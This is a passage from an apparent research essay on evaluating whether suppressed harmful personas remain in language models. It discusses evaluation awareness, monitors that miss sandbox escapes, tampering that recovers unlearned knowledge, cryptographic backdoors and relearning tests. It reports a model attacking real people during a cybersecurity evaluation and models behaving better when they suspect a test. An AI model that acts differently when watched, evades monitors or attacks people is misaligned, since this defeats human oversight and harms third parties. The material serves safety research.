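Jones and colleagues tested models on 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, then used the results to predict the worst response among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

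This method improves on counting failures, and a developer could apply it to a persona by measuring the probability of ruinous advice for each prompt. But it assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in actual use. If the test set leaves out fishing questions or Python prompts, the forecast won't account for them. A small probability also doesn't show that the persona is still in the weights, since any language model gives every answer some probability.

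### Models that suspect a test

A model can also behave differently in tests and in real use because it notices the difference between them. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

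If suspecting a test were enough to make a model behave well, the sampling argument would be much weaker. Of 3,000 clean tests, only the 120 in which the model suspected nothing would be informative. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%, or 250,000 failures in 10 million conversations. This assumption is pessimistic, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and dismiss the idea, or suspect a test and behave no differently.

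There is little evidence on how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools to review its own audits of Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

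In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, described more direct evidence that at least some models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Reducing models' awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour, and increasing their awareness reduced it. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness, which would make it harder to correct for.

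In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers reran the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

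Awareness of being tested matters most when the antagonist is deceptive. A character who is only rude has no particular reason to be polite to a tester, so tests that find no bad behavior are better evidence that rudeness has been removed than that deceptiveness has been.

Developers can also keep checking real conversations after release, but monitors miss things too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a monitor that saw only the model's actions missed 45% of the escapes attempted by a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt the escape.

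### Searching for prompts and tampering with the model

Adaptive search uses a limited number of tests much better than random sampling does. A person, an algorithm or another language model tries a prompt and revises it based on the result. Finding a prompt that brings out the persona proves that the persona is still accessible, but if the search finds none, a better one might still succeed. PACE seemed to have almost eliminated the sycophantic persona until an attacker got five attempts at each question.

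Che and colleagues likewise argue that the worst behaviour found in any prompt test is only a lower limit on the worst a model can do. They recommend also testing models by tampering with their activations or weights, for the same reason that engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect.

To test this, they used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn dangerous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. Two kinds of tampering disturbed the model's internal representations, one deleted weights and three fine-tuned the model. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions for four of the unlearning methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%.

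| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester using only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering recovered most of it. Fine-tuning for 16 steps undid the best unlearning methods. The method that best resisted tampering also made the model bad at ordinary conversation. That model scored 12% on a standard test, compared with 78% for the original.

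Tampering can also help predict how well a model will resist untried prompts. Across 65 unlearned models, those more vulnerable to several kinds of tampering also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks, and fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompt did. So if fine-tuning can't bring a persona back, prompts probably can't either. But this pattern comes from one kind of knowledge and may not hold for every persona. Ordinary training also sometimes hides a planted trigger, as in the replications of *Sleeper Agents*, so fine-tuning could make a model look safer than it is.

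The bigger problem with applying this to personas is that tampering may create the persona it seems to reveal. Fine-tuning a model on cruel answers can teach it cruelty, and steering its activations strongly enough can probably make any model say something vile. Neutral retraining, which He and colleagues used alongside retraining on bad examples, largely avoids this because mathematics exercises are unlikely to teach contempt for the user, but it is a much weaker attack.

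*TamperBench* (2026) collects many of these attacks, along with shared tests of harmful compliance and general ability. Using it would make results from different laboratories easier to compare. To test for an antagonist persona, it would also need a score for persona expression.

### Can researchers look inside and check?

A tester with access to the weights can search for the persona directly instead of waiting for it to appear, but finding nothing proves little. The usual way to find a persona direction is to compare answers the model gives when told to play two opposite characters. If training has taught the model to answer decently as either character, the answers will differ very little, whether or not the villain is still in the weights. Failing to find a direction then adds almost nothing to what the answers already showed.

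With PACE, this result is close to guaranteed, because its training makes the activations match at a chosen layer. Looking for the direction there would only check whether the training had worked as designed.

One alternative is to give the treated model text it didn't write, as Nadaf did with passages attributed to reckless or careful speakers. But a direction found this way may reflect only the model's understanding of reckless people, which it needs for tasks such as explaining a crooked adviser's behavior to a regulator.

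A disposition can also remain after a direction that once produced it is blocked. In Nadaf's experiments and those in *BLOCK-EM*, misalignment persisted or returned after researchers blocked the directions or features linked to it.

Interpretability is better at showing that a persona is present than that it is absent. If modest steering along one direction produces a consistent villain, and equally strong steering along random directions doesn't, the model can evidently still generate that character. For example, a system prompt failed to turn Gemma into a sadist until researchers also steered the model.

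#### Blind audits

Researchers can test how far to trust these methods with blind audits. One team implants an antagonist persona in some models and suppresses it, leaving other models clean. A second team then tries to tell which models are which. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

A blind audit has the advantage of measuring how often auditors miss a persona that is there and how often they report one that isn't. Measuring this accurately takes many models. If auditors caught the persona in all 20 models that had it, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 conversations. The result also applies only to personas like the implanted ones. Implanted personas usually come from a few thousand recent training examples, whereas a persona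 learned from millions of documents may be spread more widely through the network and harder to recognise as a single thing.

### Could a model hide a persona from every test?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can find certain planted faults. It gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

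"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways to plant a backdoor. One works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the fine details of the input contain a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which it differs from the original would take an infeasible amount of computation. Someone who sees examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor still can't make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training.

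The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest company runs the normal training procedure on the normal data, but tampers with the procedure's random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from a clean one, so neither prompt testing nor interpretability would reveal the backdoor.

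The proof also limits formal guarantees. Ideally, a developer would prove that a persona never appears for any prompt in a stated set. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for any training method that produces a robust classifier, an undetectable backdoor would yield a second classifier that looks the same but fails after a tiny change to any input, so no efficient test of the finished classifier could certify the first and reject the second. Language models are also hard to certify because nobody has a mathematical definition of contempt or ruinous advice. A proof could use a judge model's score instead, but it would be subject to the judge's mistakes.

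#### How far does the proof apply to personas?

The theorem assumes a dishonest trainer with a secret key. Its constructions are for classifiers, and the ones that stay hidden when someone inspects the weights cover only two simple kinds of network. A villain persona that a model learns from novels and forum threads has no key, and many ordinary descriptions bring it out.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more formal reason to think that learned personas differ from these backdoors. Suppose an attacker installs a trigger only by labelling training examples according to whether they contain it. If training succeeds, the model has learned to recognise the trigger from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training to learn it too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a trigger that is too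 hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

Antagonist personas also come from training data, so cryptography probably doesn't hide them. But Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, which a tester doesn't have when nobody knows which context brings the persona back. The result is also about working out the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a persona. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

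No test of a finished model from an untrusted source can rule out every hidden antagonist. Checking the training process may be more promising. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss proofs that a trainer followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers the trainer couldn't control. Such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they help only if the agreed procedure was safe. But they could help establish that a model had never seen certain documents.

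### The relearning test with three models

Researchers can check the fourth standard, removal, with a relearning test that compares three models. One has supposedly had the persona removed, one still has it, and one was never exposed to it. Researchers train all three on the same examples of ruinous advice and record how many examples each one needs before it gives such advice on new questions.

Let $k(\theta)$ be the number of examples that a model with weights $\theta$ needs to reach a chosen level of persona expression. Removal requires

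$$k(\theta_{\text{treated}})\;\ge\;k(\theta_{\text{never exposed}}).$$

The untreated model shows whether the test can detect the persona. If it needs as many examples as the model that was never exposed, having the persona makes no measurable difference to relearning, and the treated model's result can't show whether the persona was removed. The table gives some possible results.

| Treated | Untreated | Never exposed | What it suggests |
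|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 5,000 | The persona was suppressed |
| 5,000 | 40 | 5,000 | The persona was removed, as far as this test can detect |
| 20,000 | 40 | 5,000 | The treatment added resistance, which may hide a persona |
| 50 | 45 | 50 | The test can't tell, because any model learns the persona quickly |

Training the model on examples of the villain comes closer to the fourth standard than prompt testing does because nobody has to guess the right prompt. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way makes the examples more likely, so if most of the villain is still in the model, training should bring it back quickly.

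Parts of the design have been used before. *UNO* (2025) describes a version for image generators. It takes an unlearned model and a model that never saw the forgotten kind of image, retrains each on 20 of the forgotten images for 50 steps, and then compares what share of each model's output is of that kind. For language models, Tang and Khanna compared treated models with untreated ones, and He and colleagues compared treated models with one that had never trained on the insecure code. Nobody seems to have run all three arms on a whole persona.

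The hardest part is obtaining a model that was never exposed to the persona. If the persona was learned in pretraining, this requires a second pretraining run, which is practical only at a small scale. Researchers would also need to repeat the retraining several times for each condition, since a model could relapse early by chance in a single run.

#### When the test makes removal look better than it is

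A treated model can relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to removal. It may have gained general resistance, as the model treated with PEARL did. The never-exposed model should therefore get the same treatment before the two are compared.

A model may also fail to relearn because the treatment broke it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two that had changed mainly on the forgotten subject recovered 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Others recovered little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed. A relearning result is therefore hard to interpret unless the treated model can still learn other things normally.

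The choice of retraining data matters too. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), relearning tends to need fewer examples when they have the same format as the data used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know that format may therefore conclude that a persona is harder to restore than it is. The paper also found that even a model that had never seen the forgotten material could learn some of it from training on the material that researchers meant to keep. Without the never-exposed model for comparison, testers could mistake this new learning for recovered memory.

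#### A villain rebuilt from harmless parts

Harmless material can also lead a model to a character. *Conditional misalignment* and Gautam and colleagues both report experiments with Hitler's biography in which the model itself connected ordinary facts to him.

It is difficult to know whether the comparison model is free of the persona. A filter could delete every document in which a villain speaks or acts cruelly and still leave ordinary facts about his life, from which the model could work out much of his character. A relearning test with openly cruel examples also checks only one way the persona could return. A treated model might not take on the character after training on those examples, yet do so after training on facts that no safety filter would flag.

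A villain without a name, such as the ruinous adviser, may need even less. If the treated model and the never-exposed model both adopt that persona after 50 examples, the treated model meets the fourth standard, yet anyone who downloads it can create a crooked adviser in minutes. Researchers should therefore report how many examples each model needed as well as how the models compare.
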